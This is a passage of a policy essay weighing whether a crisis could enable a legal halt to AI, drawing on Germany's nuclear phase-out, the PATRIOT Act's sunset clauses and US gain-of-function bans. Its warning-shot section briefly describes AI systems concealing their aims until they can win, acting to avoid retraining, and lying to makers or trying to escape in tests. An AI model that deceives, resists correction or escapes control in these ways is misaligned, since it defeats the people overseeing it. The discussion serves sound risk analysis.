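E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law, while accepting that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors. It reasoned that when a technology carries a tiny chance of enormous harm, deciding whether to tolerate the risk is largely political, and that the legislature may respond to an event that changes only the public's awareness of the risk. The companies also complained that the legislature had not properly investigated the facts or justified its decision, but the judges found no separate constitutional duty to do either. The Bundestag could therefore do what a regulator using section 19(3) could not. This precedent is encouraging for supporters of an AI halt, at least in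 Germany, because a warning shot might frighten people without proving anything new.

The Court required no compensation for the loss of the allowances added in 2010 themselves, because the companies had given nothing in return for them and had held them for only a few months. But the 2002 allowances were part of a bargain that the government had promised to honour, and the fixed closing dates meant that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use all of theirs in their own reactors. RWE stood to lose about four years of one reactor's output, and Vattenfall about four and a half. The Court ordered the legislature to remedy this by June 2018, and to compensate companies for investments they had made in reliance on the 2010 extension.

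The legislature missed the deadline. It passed an amendment in July 2018, but the Federal Constitutional Court held in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that the amendment had never entered into force. In March 2021, ten years after the accident, the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.43 billion: €1.425 billion to Vattenfall, €880 million to RWE, €80 million to EnBW and €42.5 million to E.ON. In return, the companies dropped their remaining lawsuits over the phase-out. The anti-nuclear group WISE International had reported in 2016 that the industry was talking about €19 billion, roughly eight times as much.

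### A decision kept or a decision locked in

The last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022. That year Russia cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany after invading Ukraine, and electricity prices soared. The Bundestag let the reactors run for a few more months, and they closed on 15 April 2023.

One reading is that Germany kept to a democratic decision. Parties across most of the political spectrum had voted for the 2011 law, and governments formed after three later elections left it in place, although a simple majority could have repealed it. WISE International reported that about 70 percent of Germans opposed nuclear power in regular polls. Emissions also did not rise the way critics had feared. Renewables grew from about 17 percent of electricity consumption in 2010 to more than half in 2023. That year, when the last reactors closed, German power stations generated less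 electricity from coal than at any time since the 1960s.

The other reading is that a hurried decision became hard to reverse. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and the largest part of the cost was early deaths from air pollution. Coal use eventually fell, but it could have fallen sooner if the reactors had kept running. Public opinion had also turned against the exit by April 2023, when a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent of Germans thought it was wrong and 34 percent thought it was right.

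By then the phase-out was hard to reverse. Because the closing dates were fixed, the operators had stopped ordering fuel and had planned for their staff to leave, and the reactors had not undergone a major safety review due in 2019. The law led everyone involved to prepare for closure, which made changing course more expensive every year, even though the law did not forbid it.

How much of this was due to the haste of 2011 depends on the baseline. The law took away 1,804 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity compared with the 2010 extension, but about a twentieth as much compared with the 2002 phase-out. The latter estimate comes from the Federal Constitutional Court's figures for the two companies that lost out, which total between 82 and 89 terawatt-hours. Germany had therefore already decided in 2002, after long negotiations and without an emergency, to give up most of this nuclear power.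 That favours the first reading, though closing eight reactors at once did bring forward some of the pollution.

### What a prepared moratorium would need

A prepared version of the moratorium would start with a statute that allows a whole class of facilities to be shut down when an accident anywhere casts doubt on safety assumptions they share. The legislature would thereby decide in advance that uncertainty is reason enough for a shutdown. Such a power is easier to abuse than section 19(3), so it would need a short time limit.

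The statute could also set an emergency procedure, with a day or two for written comments before the stop and a full hearing once it has begun. The Hessischer Landtag's inquiry concluded that a hearing would not have made the Biblis orders lawful, because their grounds were faulty too. But in a hearing RWE would probably have asked what exactly was dangerous at Biblis, and officials would have learned before issuing the orders that they had no good answer.

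Germany would have avoided much of its decade of litigation if it had already had compensation rules that stated which losses the public covers and which level of government pays. The 2016 judgment suggests a sensible distinction between investments a company made because the state had promised stability and profits it only hoped for. For AI, that could mean compensating companies for some idle data centres but not for expected earnings from models they have not yet trained.

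The German moratorium also had an end date but no criteria for deciding what should happen then. When Merkel announced it, before the safety review had begun, she said that the situation after the moratorium would be different. In May the government's reactor safety commission found that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been, yet the seven reactors stayed shut.

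The Biblis orders lapsed on 18 June, seven weeks before the new law took effect. Hesse's regulator telephoned the plant to say that a restart was not wanted and that the state would prevent one, although officials had not yet agreed on the legal arguments. An early draft of a letter from the state premier acknowledged RWE's formal right to restart the second reactor. RWE could not have restarted it before the new law took effect, because maintenance was unfinished. An AI company, by contrast, could probably resume a paused training run the day such an order lapsed.

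## The USA PATRIOT Act and emergency laws that last

The USA PATRIOT Act gave American investigators wider powers to tap telephones, search homes and collect private records. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The Justice Department could draft it quickly because much of the content was old, including some proposals that Congress had rejected in the 1990s. Legislators uneasy about the new powers set many of them to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of those permanent in 2006.

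Supporters of an AI halt could cite the USA PATRIOT Act as a success for preparation, since officials with proposals ready got most of what they wanted within weeks. Critics of the strategy can also cite it as an example of lock-in.

### Proposals that Congress had refused

When Congress considered new powers against terrorism after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed allowing emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases, but Republicans voted to set the proposal aside. Senator Patrick Leahy pointed out in the 2001 debate that one of those Republicans, John Ashcroft, was now attorney general and was asking for much more (Congressional Record, *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001*, 2001).

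In 1996, House and Senate negotiators dropped a plan to add certain terrorist offences to the list of crimes that justify a wiretap. A senator complained in the Congressional Record that they had "disemboweled" the bill. Conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats also removed a provision on "roving" wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone, according to RCR Wireless' *Anti-Terrorism Legislation Including Wiretap Provision Passed*.

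The PATRIOT Act revived both ideas in 2001. Section 201 added terrorist offences to the list of crimes for which investigators could seek wiretaps. Section 206 extended roving wiretaps, previously allowed only in some criminal cases, to intelligence investigations.

Ashcroft gave the drafting to Viet Dinh, an assistant attorney general, who asked agents and prosecutors around the country what they needed. *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (Wong, 2005) recounts that Dinh's office collected about fifty proposals, most of which had been made before. Two days after the attacks, Dinh told Ashcroft that the package would be ready the next day. Senator Russ Feingold, the only senator to vote against the Act, said that some of it came from an FBI "wish list" that Congress had already rejected.

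These proposals did not necessarily match what had gone wrong before the attacks. In August 2001 FBI agents had detained Zacarias Moussaoui, whom they suspected of planning an attack with an airliner, and wanted to search his laptop. The law on intelligence searches required the FBI to show that he was working for a foreign power or terrorist group, and the FBI concluded that it could not. Congress did not remove this requirement for foreigners until 2004, when it passed the "lone wolf" provision. The Justice Department acknowledged in 2009 that it had never relied on the provision in an investigation (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*).

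An AI bill written today might fit the eventual incident just as badly, and legislators might pass it anyway because it is already drafted.

### Six weeks in Congress

Ashcroft delivered the bill on 19 September and wanted Congress to pass it by the end of that week. The House Judiciary Committee instead negotiated its own version, which would have let the new powers expire after two years, and approved it 36 to 0. The Senate skipped its committee stage and passed a different bill 96 to 1 on 11 October.

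The next morning, House leaders replaced the committee's bill with a new text close to the Senate's. *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 2975, PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001), the Congressional Record of the debate, shows how little members knew about the new text. One said it was 187 pages long and that nobody had had time even to skim it. David Obey, a Democrat, said that members would "vote blind". The rules allowed one hour of debate and no amendments from the floor, and the House passed the bill by 337 to 79. After further negotiation, the final version passed the House by 357 to 66 on 24 October and the Senate by 98 to 1 the next day.

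Congress did change the bill. It refused to let prosecutors use evidence from foreign wiretaps that would have been illegal in the United States. It also refused to let the government freeze assets unrelated to a crime before conviction, a power the Justice Department had wanted for years. The administration tried to remove the sunset clause during the final negotiations and failed. A few weeks of bargaining improved the bill considerably, though most members took no part.

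But the negotiators overlooked national security letters, which are demands for phone, bank and credit records that the FBI issues without a judge's approval. The Act let the FBI use them without evidence that the person concerned was a spy or terrorist. Bendix and Quirk (2013), in *Institutional Failure in Surveillance Policymaking*, found that no member of Congress mentioned the letters in the 2001 floor debates. The sunset clause did not cover them either, probably because they were in a different part of the Act from the other surveillance powers. The FBI issued about 140,000 of them between 2003 and 2005.

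### What happened when the powers expired

Sixteen sections of the act were due to expire on 31 December 2005. That month, supporters of a renewal bill fell seven votes short of ending debate in the Senate, as the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Blocks the Renewal of Patriot Act* reported. Bush responded to a proposed six-month extension by saying that "the terrorist threat to America will not expire on that schedule", according to the newspaper's *New Life for Patriot Act Is No Bush Win*. In March 2006, after shorter extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 sections permanent. It extended the other two, section 206 on roving wiretaps and section 215 on business records, to the end of 2009.

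Legislators had little evidence when they voted to renew the Act. The Department of Justice told them in its *USA PATRIOT Act reauthorization views letter* that there were "no verified abuses of the Act". Congress ordered independent audits of national security letters and section 215 as part of the renewal, so the results arrived a year or more after the vote.

Section 215 became the most controversial part of the Act. Before 2001, intelligence investigators could get a court order for only four kinds of business records, such as those of car rental and storage companies, and had to give specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign agent. Section 215 extended the orders to "any tangible things" and dropped the requirement for such facts. Librarians campaigned against it because they feared the FBI would collect reading records. In 2006 Congress responded by requiring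 the government to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an investigation. An audit later found that the FBI had obtained only 36 such orders in five years and had never used them to get library records.

That same year, the government began using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers, times and lengths of calls. It argued that all the records were relevant because analysts needed the full set to find a terrorist's unknown contacts. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting phone records without using section 215 since shortly after the attacks, so the section gave a legal basis to an existing practice.

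Some members of Congress received secret briefings, but only two senators, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, objected. Many others learned of the programme in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. James Sensenbrenner, who had led the House committee in 2001, said that Congress had meant to allow access to specific information for specific investigations. In July the House voted 217 to 205 against a proposal to end the programme.

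Section 215's defenders lost their advantage when it came up for renewal again. It expired on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored the power with new limits. An order now had to name something specific, such as a person, account or device, and could not cover all of a phone company's customers. The government could still get records of calls up to two steps away from a suspect's number. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of call records because phone companies had sent data that the agency had no authority to receive.

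Section 215, roving wiretaps and the lone wolf provision expired together on 15 March 2020. The House had just passed a renewal bill that would have ended the call-records programme, but President Donald Trump threatened to veto it and two Republican senators threatened to delay it. One of the senators, Mike Lee, argued in the Congressional Record (2020) that the government had used its surveillance powers to spy on Trump's 2016 campaign. The Senate passed a 77-day extension. Savage (2020) reported in *House Departs Without Vote to Extend Expired F.B.I. Spy Tools* that House Democrats then left Washington after approving pandemic relief and never voted on the extension. In May the Senate passed an amended renewal by 80 to 16, but the two chambers never agreed on a text. The powers had still not been renewed in March 2021, although investigators could keep using them in cases that had begun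 before they expired.

The 2015 reform is good evidence that a sunset clause can force a legislature to reconsider a power. The 2020 lapse is much weaker evidence, because large majorities in both chambers wanted some kind of renewal, but a political quarrel and a pandemic prevented it.

### How emergency powers become permanent

Lock-in begins when an agency hires staff, writes procedures and builds systems around a new power. The FBI, for example, put the records it obtained through national security letters into databases that 17,000 federal agents could search. Taking the power away then disrupts everyday work, much as reversing Germany's nuclear phase-out would have by 2022. The people who use the power also know the most about whether it works, and they have reason to defend it.

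Repealing the power also requires its own majority. In the United States, a bill has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the president can veto it. In 2007 and 2009, when Democrats controlled Congress, they introduced bills to make the FBI discard irrelevant records obtained through national security letters, but the bills died in committee. The Justice Department eventually adopted such a rule itself, but a later administration could withdraw it.

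Politicians also risk more by ending a power than by keeping it. Hardly anyone will blame them for keeping a useless power, but if they end one and terrorists attack, opponents will bring up the vote whether or not the power would have helped. Bendix and Quirk add that surveillance directly affects fairly few people, so politicians lose few votes by expanding it.

Officials find new uses for a broadly worded power while it remains in force, as they did with the words "any tangible things" and "relevant". Secrecy makes this easier, because neither the public nor most legislators can object to an interpretation they have never seen. Officials under pressure may also apply older laws to things they weren't written for, as the US government did when it used export controls against Anthropic's AI models in June 2026.

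A sunset clause directly addresses only one of these problems, by requiring a majority to keep a power rather than to end it. Legislators still fear being blamed for the next attack and still depend on the agency for information.

### Whether sunset clauses work

The broader record of sunset clauses is mixed. Thirty-six American states passed laws between 1976 and 1981 requiring agencies to justify their existence periodically or close. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in a 1990 survey that about a dozen of these states had repealed or suspended the reviews, which took up a lot of legislators' time.

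Security laws often stay in force past their original expiry dates. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs. It kept renewing or replacing the law for a quarter of a century, until a permanent one took its place. Canada is a partial exception. In 2007 its House of Commons refused to renew two police powers created in 2001, but Parliament restored them in 2013.

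Temporary restrictions on an industry can be easier to end than the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers. The American ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and Congress let it expire in 2004. Gun makers and gun owners had opposed the ban, and to end it they only had to block its renewal. AI companies would be in a similar position under a temporary halt, which suggests that a halt with a sunset clause would be more likely to lapse than the surveillance powers were.

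These cases are too few and too different to show how much a sunset clause changes the outcome. Legislatures tend to attach sunsets to their most controversial measures, which would attract scrutiny anyway. But the PATRIOT Act suggests two improvements to sunset clauses. Expiry dates should recur, since the two sections that kept theirs in 2006 received much more attention afterwards than most of the 14 that became permanent. Independent auditors should also report before each vote, so that legislators need not rely on the agency that wants the power renewed.

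### Trusting governments to correct themselves

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule are less worried about lock-in. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) and *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they reject the "ratchet" idea that each emergency permanently reduces civil liberties. The United States restored the right to challenge detention in court after the Civil War and closed its internment camps after the Second World War, and civil liberties later grew stronger. Posner and Vermeule accept that governments make mistakes in emergencies, but doubt that judges would do better or that governments err in only one direction. They conclude that courts and legislatures should generally defer to the executive, which can act fastest and has the best information.

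Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, expects each new attack to bring another round of restrictions. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposes letting the president act alone for a week or two. A simple majority in Congress could then extend the emergency powers for about two months. Further two-month extensions would need 60 percent of the vote, then 70 percent, and 80 percent from then on. A minority could therefore end an emergency even if most legislators were afraid to.

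The history of the PATRIOT Act partly supports Posner and Vermeule, because the government eventually restricted both national security letters and the bulk collection of phone records. But these corrections depended on newspapers and a leak, and the government had been collecting the phone records under section 215 for seven years before the public learned the details. Deferring to the executive because it has the best information is risky when the executive also decides who else gets that information.

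Ackerman's rule would not have stopped the Act in 2001, when 81 percent of voting House members supported even the first version. It might have ended some powers in December 2005, when the renewal bill fell short of 60 percent in the Senate. But in May 2020, 83 percent of voting senators supported an amended renewal, which would have met his highest threshold in that chamber. The rule works best when fear fades as the required majority rises, but fear of terrorism faded slowly and unevenly.

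Escalating majorities suit an AI halt even less. Ackerman had in mind emergencies that pass, such as the weeks after an attack when police may need to detain suspects. The danger that prompts an AI halt could grow with time. Under an 80 percent rule, just over a fifth of either chamber could block renewal and let development restart without any evidence that it had become safer. Escalating majorities make more sense for the harshest enforcement powers, such as secret searches of data centres, than for the limit on AI training.

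### What could lock in after an AI incident

A halt might become impossible to lift because politicians would fear being blamed for whatever happened next. This is most likely if the law requires proof that advanced AI is safe without saying what would count as proof. But there would also be strong pressure to end the halt. AI companies would know exactly what it cost them and could pay lobbyists to fight it, whereas most of the people whose records the FBI collected did not know about the collection and could not organise against it.

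The monitoring system is more likely to last. An agency that tracks chips and inspects data centres would have staff, a budget and detailed knowledge of who is computing what. Police and tax authorities would soon want to use that knowledge for their own purposes. Drafters can reduce this risk by listing what inspectors may collect, forbidding other uses of it, and requiring the government to publish its legal interpretations. Such limits are much easier to negotiate before an incident than in the weeks after one, which is a good reason to prepare the text early.

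Supporters of a halt also have the opposite worry, that a weak law will satisfy the demand for a strong one. After a frightening incident, legislators might require companies to report accidents, announce that they have dealt with the problem, and move on. Congress seemed at risk of doing something similar in October 2001. Obey complained that the House was rushing through surveillance powers before voting on an airport security bill, which the Senate had passed by 100 to 0 and which dealt much more directly with hijacking. But Congress passed an airport security law in November, so the PATRIOT Act had not ended its willingness to act. The opportunity to legislate was unusually large then, and a smaller AI incident might allow only one bill to pass.

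## COVID-19 and the chance that no window opens

If COVID-19 did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, an AI warning shot may not lead them to halt AI. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made this argument in the LessWrong post *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022).

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus or another pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily between mammals, to learn how it might evolve and to design vaccines against it. Critics fear that an enhanced virus could escape from the laboratory. Nobody has established whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident or with an infected animal.

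Soares's argument has five steps:

1. The pandemic was an enormous warning. It killed tens of millions of people, cost trillions of dollars, and may have come from a laboratory.
2. Banning gain-of-function research should have been easy. Governments often pay for it, few scientists do it, and Soares thinks it has little benefit.
3. Governments did not ban it, even though people tried to persuade them.
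4. Halting AI would be much harder, because companies have a great deal of money at stake and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.
5. Governments are therefore unlikely to halt AI after a warning shot.

Soares added that anyone who still expects governments to change their minds should explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021. In August 2025, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, repeated the COVID-19 argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the origin of the virus doesn't matter to the argument, because even a remote chance that research had killed millions of people should have been enough for a ban.

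The third step was accurate when Soares wrote it, but the United States has since stopped funding much of this research.

### What governments did about virus research

In 2011 two teams of scientists announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. Other scientists were alarmed, but the American government kept funding such work until 2014, when its own laboratories had a series of accidents. Nobody fell ill, but dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom, and a laboratory shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1.

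These incidents spurred the government to act, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015). On 17 October the U.S. government (2014) paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. None of the accidents had involved such an experiment. But critics had been arguing against these experiments since 2011, and in July 2014 a group that included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had publicly called for limits on them.

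The government planned to spend a year weighing the risks and benefits, but the pause lasted three. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, lifted it in December 2017 with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). From then on, a federal panel reviewed risky proposals before they could receive money. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, NIH director Francis Collins said this was not a big change because the agency had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments during the pause.

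COVID-19 then led to several years of argument over research on enhanced viruses, but no ban. Axios' *The two-sided risks of lab-enhanced viruses* (May 2021) presented the argument that an accident with an enhanced virus could kill millions, and the counterargument that a ban might stop research that protects the world from the next pandemic. The Congressional Research Service (2022) reported that members of both chambers of Congress had introduced bills to ban the research in various forms, and that the Senate had voted to end federal funding for it in China. A Senate bill to permanently bring back the moratorium stalled.

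The White House tightened the review rules in May 2024. The pandemic and concern about American-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan prompted the change, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The new rules covered more experiments than before but fewer than officials had proposed a year earlier. Lipsitch gave them an A minus, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times*.

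In May 2025, just before those rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House had written a stricter policy. In June the NIH gave the scientists it funds twelve days to search their projects for such work, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. Trump's order allowed 120 days for the new policy, but officials took more than fourteen months to write it.

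The result was the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House approved on 20 July 2026. It forbids federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the research could also do serious harm to society. An independent board must review borderline projects, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. Stopping privately funded research would take an act of Congress. According to the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects flagged under the 2025 order stay on hold until the board exists and agencies have published their guidance, which was due in mid-November.

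Even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying that agencies could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

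The ban's seven outcomes come almost word for word from a 2012 policy, which used them to select experiments for extra review and applied them to only 15 pathogens and toxins. Tuberculosis was not one of the 15. In 2025, officials broadened the list by dropping the limit to certain pathogens, and used it to define what the government would refuse to fund. Someone could do the same with a list of AI experiments that a careful drafter had prepared in advance only to mark them for closer inspection.

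### A late window

The American ban is a partial answer to Soares, who wrote in 2022 that advocates had achieved "approximately nothing". But it came more than five years after the pandemic began, applies only to one government's funding, and could be withdrawn by a later president. Soares's standard was a global ban, and there is still nothing close to one, even in the WHO pandemic agreement of 2025.

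COVID-19 probably contributed to the ban. The dispute over its origin turned a technical question about research grants into a political cause, and Zimmer and Mueller describe how the debate grew sharper as politicians took it up. But by May 2025 the pandemic emergency had been over for two years, and no new evidence had settled where the virus came from. The government had changed, however, and the NIH's new director, Jay Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, presented the policy as keeping a promise from his confirmation hearing. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposal had existed for years, and an election brought in people with a motive to act.

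Tighter reviews slowly became politically possible after the disaster, and a ban became possible with a change of president. This is mildly encouraging for people who want to prepare proposals, since a proposal can still be useful after the crisis that inspired it has passed. It is much less encouraging for a halt to AI, because five years might be far too long to wait if AI systems keep improving at their current speed.

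The comparison between 2014 and 2020 also fits poorly with the idea that bigger disasters open bigger windows. A few accidents that harmed nobody led to a moratorium within months, while a pandemic that killed millions led to none for five years. The most likely explanation is that nobody disputed the 2014 accidents, because the government's own laboratories had made the mistakes and admitted them, whereas the origin of COVID-19 depended on evidence that China would not release. If so, a small AI incident that a company promptly admits could have more political effect than a much larger one whose cause is disputed.

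### How much one failure proves

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts, replied to Soares's post that COVID-19 is only one example. He argued that governments can be competent at one task and incompetent at an easier one, so he thought there was still some hope, perhaps 10 percent, of a sane response to AI. Another commenter noted that few states have built nuclear weapons, though many had strong reasons to want them, and that limiting their spread was surely harder than banning some virus experiments would have been.

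The more likely a ban was to begin with, the more its absence should lower anyone's hopes. Suppose someone in 2019 thought governments were equally likely to be able or unable to respond well to a warning. If responsive governments would have banned the research with 90 percent probability and unresponsive ones with 10 percent, the lack of a ban cuts the chance that governments are responsive from 50 percent to 10 percent. But if even responsive governments would have banned it with only 40 percent probability, that chance falls only to 40 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that Soares's argument depends mostly on the claim that a ban was easy.

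That claim is open to doubt. Many microbiologists think the research is useful, and officials usually ask microbiologists. Officials who believed that the virus came from an animal would not have seen the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, made a good point in reply, which is that governments also neglected vaccine development, even though vaccines help against natural viruses too. He added that the step from a possible laboratory leak to a proven one is much smaller than the step from an accident with today's AI to a superintelligence that kills everyone.

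It is also unclear how hard anyone had pushed for a ban. Soares mentioned "valiant effort", but several commenters could not think of any organised campaign for one by the effective altruism movement, the donors and researchers he was addressing. They noted that far more of its members were working on AI policy. If there was no such campaign, the pandemic is weaker evidence of what happens when advocates have a proposal and the connections to promote it.

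Commenters also reported the futurist Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban when nobody wants them very much. CFCs had replacements, and chemical weapons had turned out to be of limited use in war. AI would be hard to ban by this test, because the companies that build it, their customers and the armed forces of several countries all want it. This supports the fourth step of Soares's argument better than COVID-19 does.

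Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who both work on AI safety, replied that they had never expected warning shots to work mainly through governments. They hoped a frightening incident would convince AI companies that the risk was real and lead them to spend more on safety. That response is plausible at a company whose managers already worry about the risk, but it is unlikely to lead to a halt. A company that stopped alone would lose business to its rivals, so most supporters of a halt want governments to impose one.

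### Four ways a warning could fail

A sufficiently dangerous system might give no warning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to defeat humanity would have every reason to behave well until it was confident of winning, so it would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any survivable disaster would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system. This argument allows for many accidents, but it implies that none would fully show the danger that supporters of a halt care about most.

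People could draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and ask for permission to build a better system to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that the model had been too stupid to notice and that a smarter one would be safer. Neither response is obviously foolish, because defenders need good tools and a more capable model might well be harder to trick.

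Alarm has sometimes led to a race. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the United States went on to build its own. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Congress put large sums into science and education within a year. An AI incident could have the same effect if it made American officials afraid of China's progress.

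Small incidents may also get people used to AI misbehaving. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, and the reaction was "a collective shrug". People could dismiss each case, for example because the test was artificial or the success rate was low, and the next, slightly more competent attempt then no longer seemed new. This argument is somewhat weaker than when they made it in 2025, because American legislators responded to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026. But habituation takes time, and one response doesn't show how legislators will treat the fifth or tenth such incident.

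Finally, the public may never agree on what happened, particularly if the company that built the AI system holds most of the evidence. People could easily blame a reckless chief executive or a hostile government instead of AI development itself. Because the cause of COVID-19 was disputed, each political camp had its own account of the pandemic, and by 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares thought this might have made the research harder to restrict worldwide.

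### Why a partial warning might be enough

People who expect no warning imagine one AI system becoming vastly more capable in a short time and planning patiently throughout. But companies have been replacing their models every few months, so a system with aims of its own might expect the next round of training to remove them and act in desperation before it was ready. AI abilities are also uneven, and a system that is brilliant at programming but poor at judging people could overestimate its chances and get caught. Both possibilities make partial failures more likely, though neither guarantees that one will happen in time to serve as a warning.

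Forecasts of a warning shot differ widely, even among people who share the same worries. Under Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen put the chance below 10 percent, while the forecaster Eli Lifland put it at 75 percent. Lifland counted events that frighten people about AI even if they don't closely resemble the danger experts fear. He then estimated the chance that advocates would have a good plan (50 percent), that they would have enough influence to get it carried out (35 percent), and that the plan would turn a disastrous future into a good one (5 percent). Multiplying all four gives about 0.66 percent. On these rough figures, guaranteeing a good plan would double the result to 1.3 percent. But the main obstacle is the plan's low chance of success once carried out, and a window would not remove it.

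Lifland's looser definition fits the 2014 pause, when accidents with anthrax and smallpox led to limits on a different kind of research. Yudkowsky and Soares give another example: after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had not carried them out, because some American officials already wanted to. They think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence if enough of them were prepared beforehand.

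The Iraq example should make supporters of a halt uncomfortable. It shows that a prepared group can redirect a crisis, but the invasion rested on false claims about Iraqi weapons and did lasting damage to trust in the officials who made them. An advocate who says that an accident with a weak system proves the danger of superintelligence takes a similar risk. It would be more honest to say that the accident shows how poorly companies control their current systems and to argue separately about future ones, and that case would probably hold up longer.

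Political attention can also come without a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest it could come from a new technique that makes AI systems act on their own initiative, or from a social effect of AI that turns people against it. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 caused no dramatic harm, yet it led governments around the world to take up AI policy within months. Elections can also bring attention, as happened with the virus-research ban. These other routes weaken the claim that no window will open, since people who make it usually have disasters in mind. They also make preparation harder, because a new government looking for a popular policy will want a different text from one responding to an emergency.

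### Waiting for a disaster

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object when their allies say that the public will never listen until a terrible event serves as a warning shot, and will then need little persuasion. They see this as an excuse for putting off the tedious work of petitions, meetings and arguments with sceptical neighbours. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise advise against "doing nothing and praying for a minor catastrophe". They argue that a warning affects only people who already have some idea of what it would mean, so the persuasion has to come first.

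The history of virus research supports them on this point. Lipsitch and other critics spent years explaining why certain experiments worried them, and when the accidents of 2014 happened, officials already knew what the critics wanted. Preparation and present advocacy are mostly the same work, since a campaigner who explains a draft law to a legislator today is doing both. They compete mainly for money and staff. An organisation that expects a sudden opportunity has reason to keep some money and staff in reserve, while one that expects slow persuasion should use them now. The evidence that windows are unpredictable favours keeping only a small reserve.

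The simpler, moral objection is that people who work to prevent disasters should not hope for one. Planning for a disaster is different from wanting it, just as hospitals rehearse for train crashes without hoping for them. Some supporters would answer that they hope only for a small disaster in place of a much larger one, but nobody can choose to trade one for the other. A small disaster might change nothing, and its victims would then have died without making anyone safer.

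Hoping for a disaster can also distort an advocate's judgment. Measures that make today's AI systems more reliable make a warning shot less likely, so an advocate who is counting on one may be slower to support them. Such an advocate also has a motive to exaggerate every incident. Officials who catch an advocate exaggerating once will be less inclined to believe the next warning, even if it is real.

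## Building the capacity to halt AI in advance

Supporters of a halt who do not want to wait for a disaster can work now on the capacity to halt AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's Technical Governance Team calls this capacity an "Off Switch" and makes it the main request to governments. Governments could build it now and decide later whether to use it.

The Off Switch would let a legitimate authority, such as the American government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, stop dangerous AI work worldwide. It would have several levels, so a government worried about one escaped system would not have to shut down everything. After dealing with an emergency, governments could pause development for months or years, and then agree on a moratorium that might last decades.

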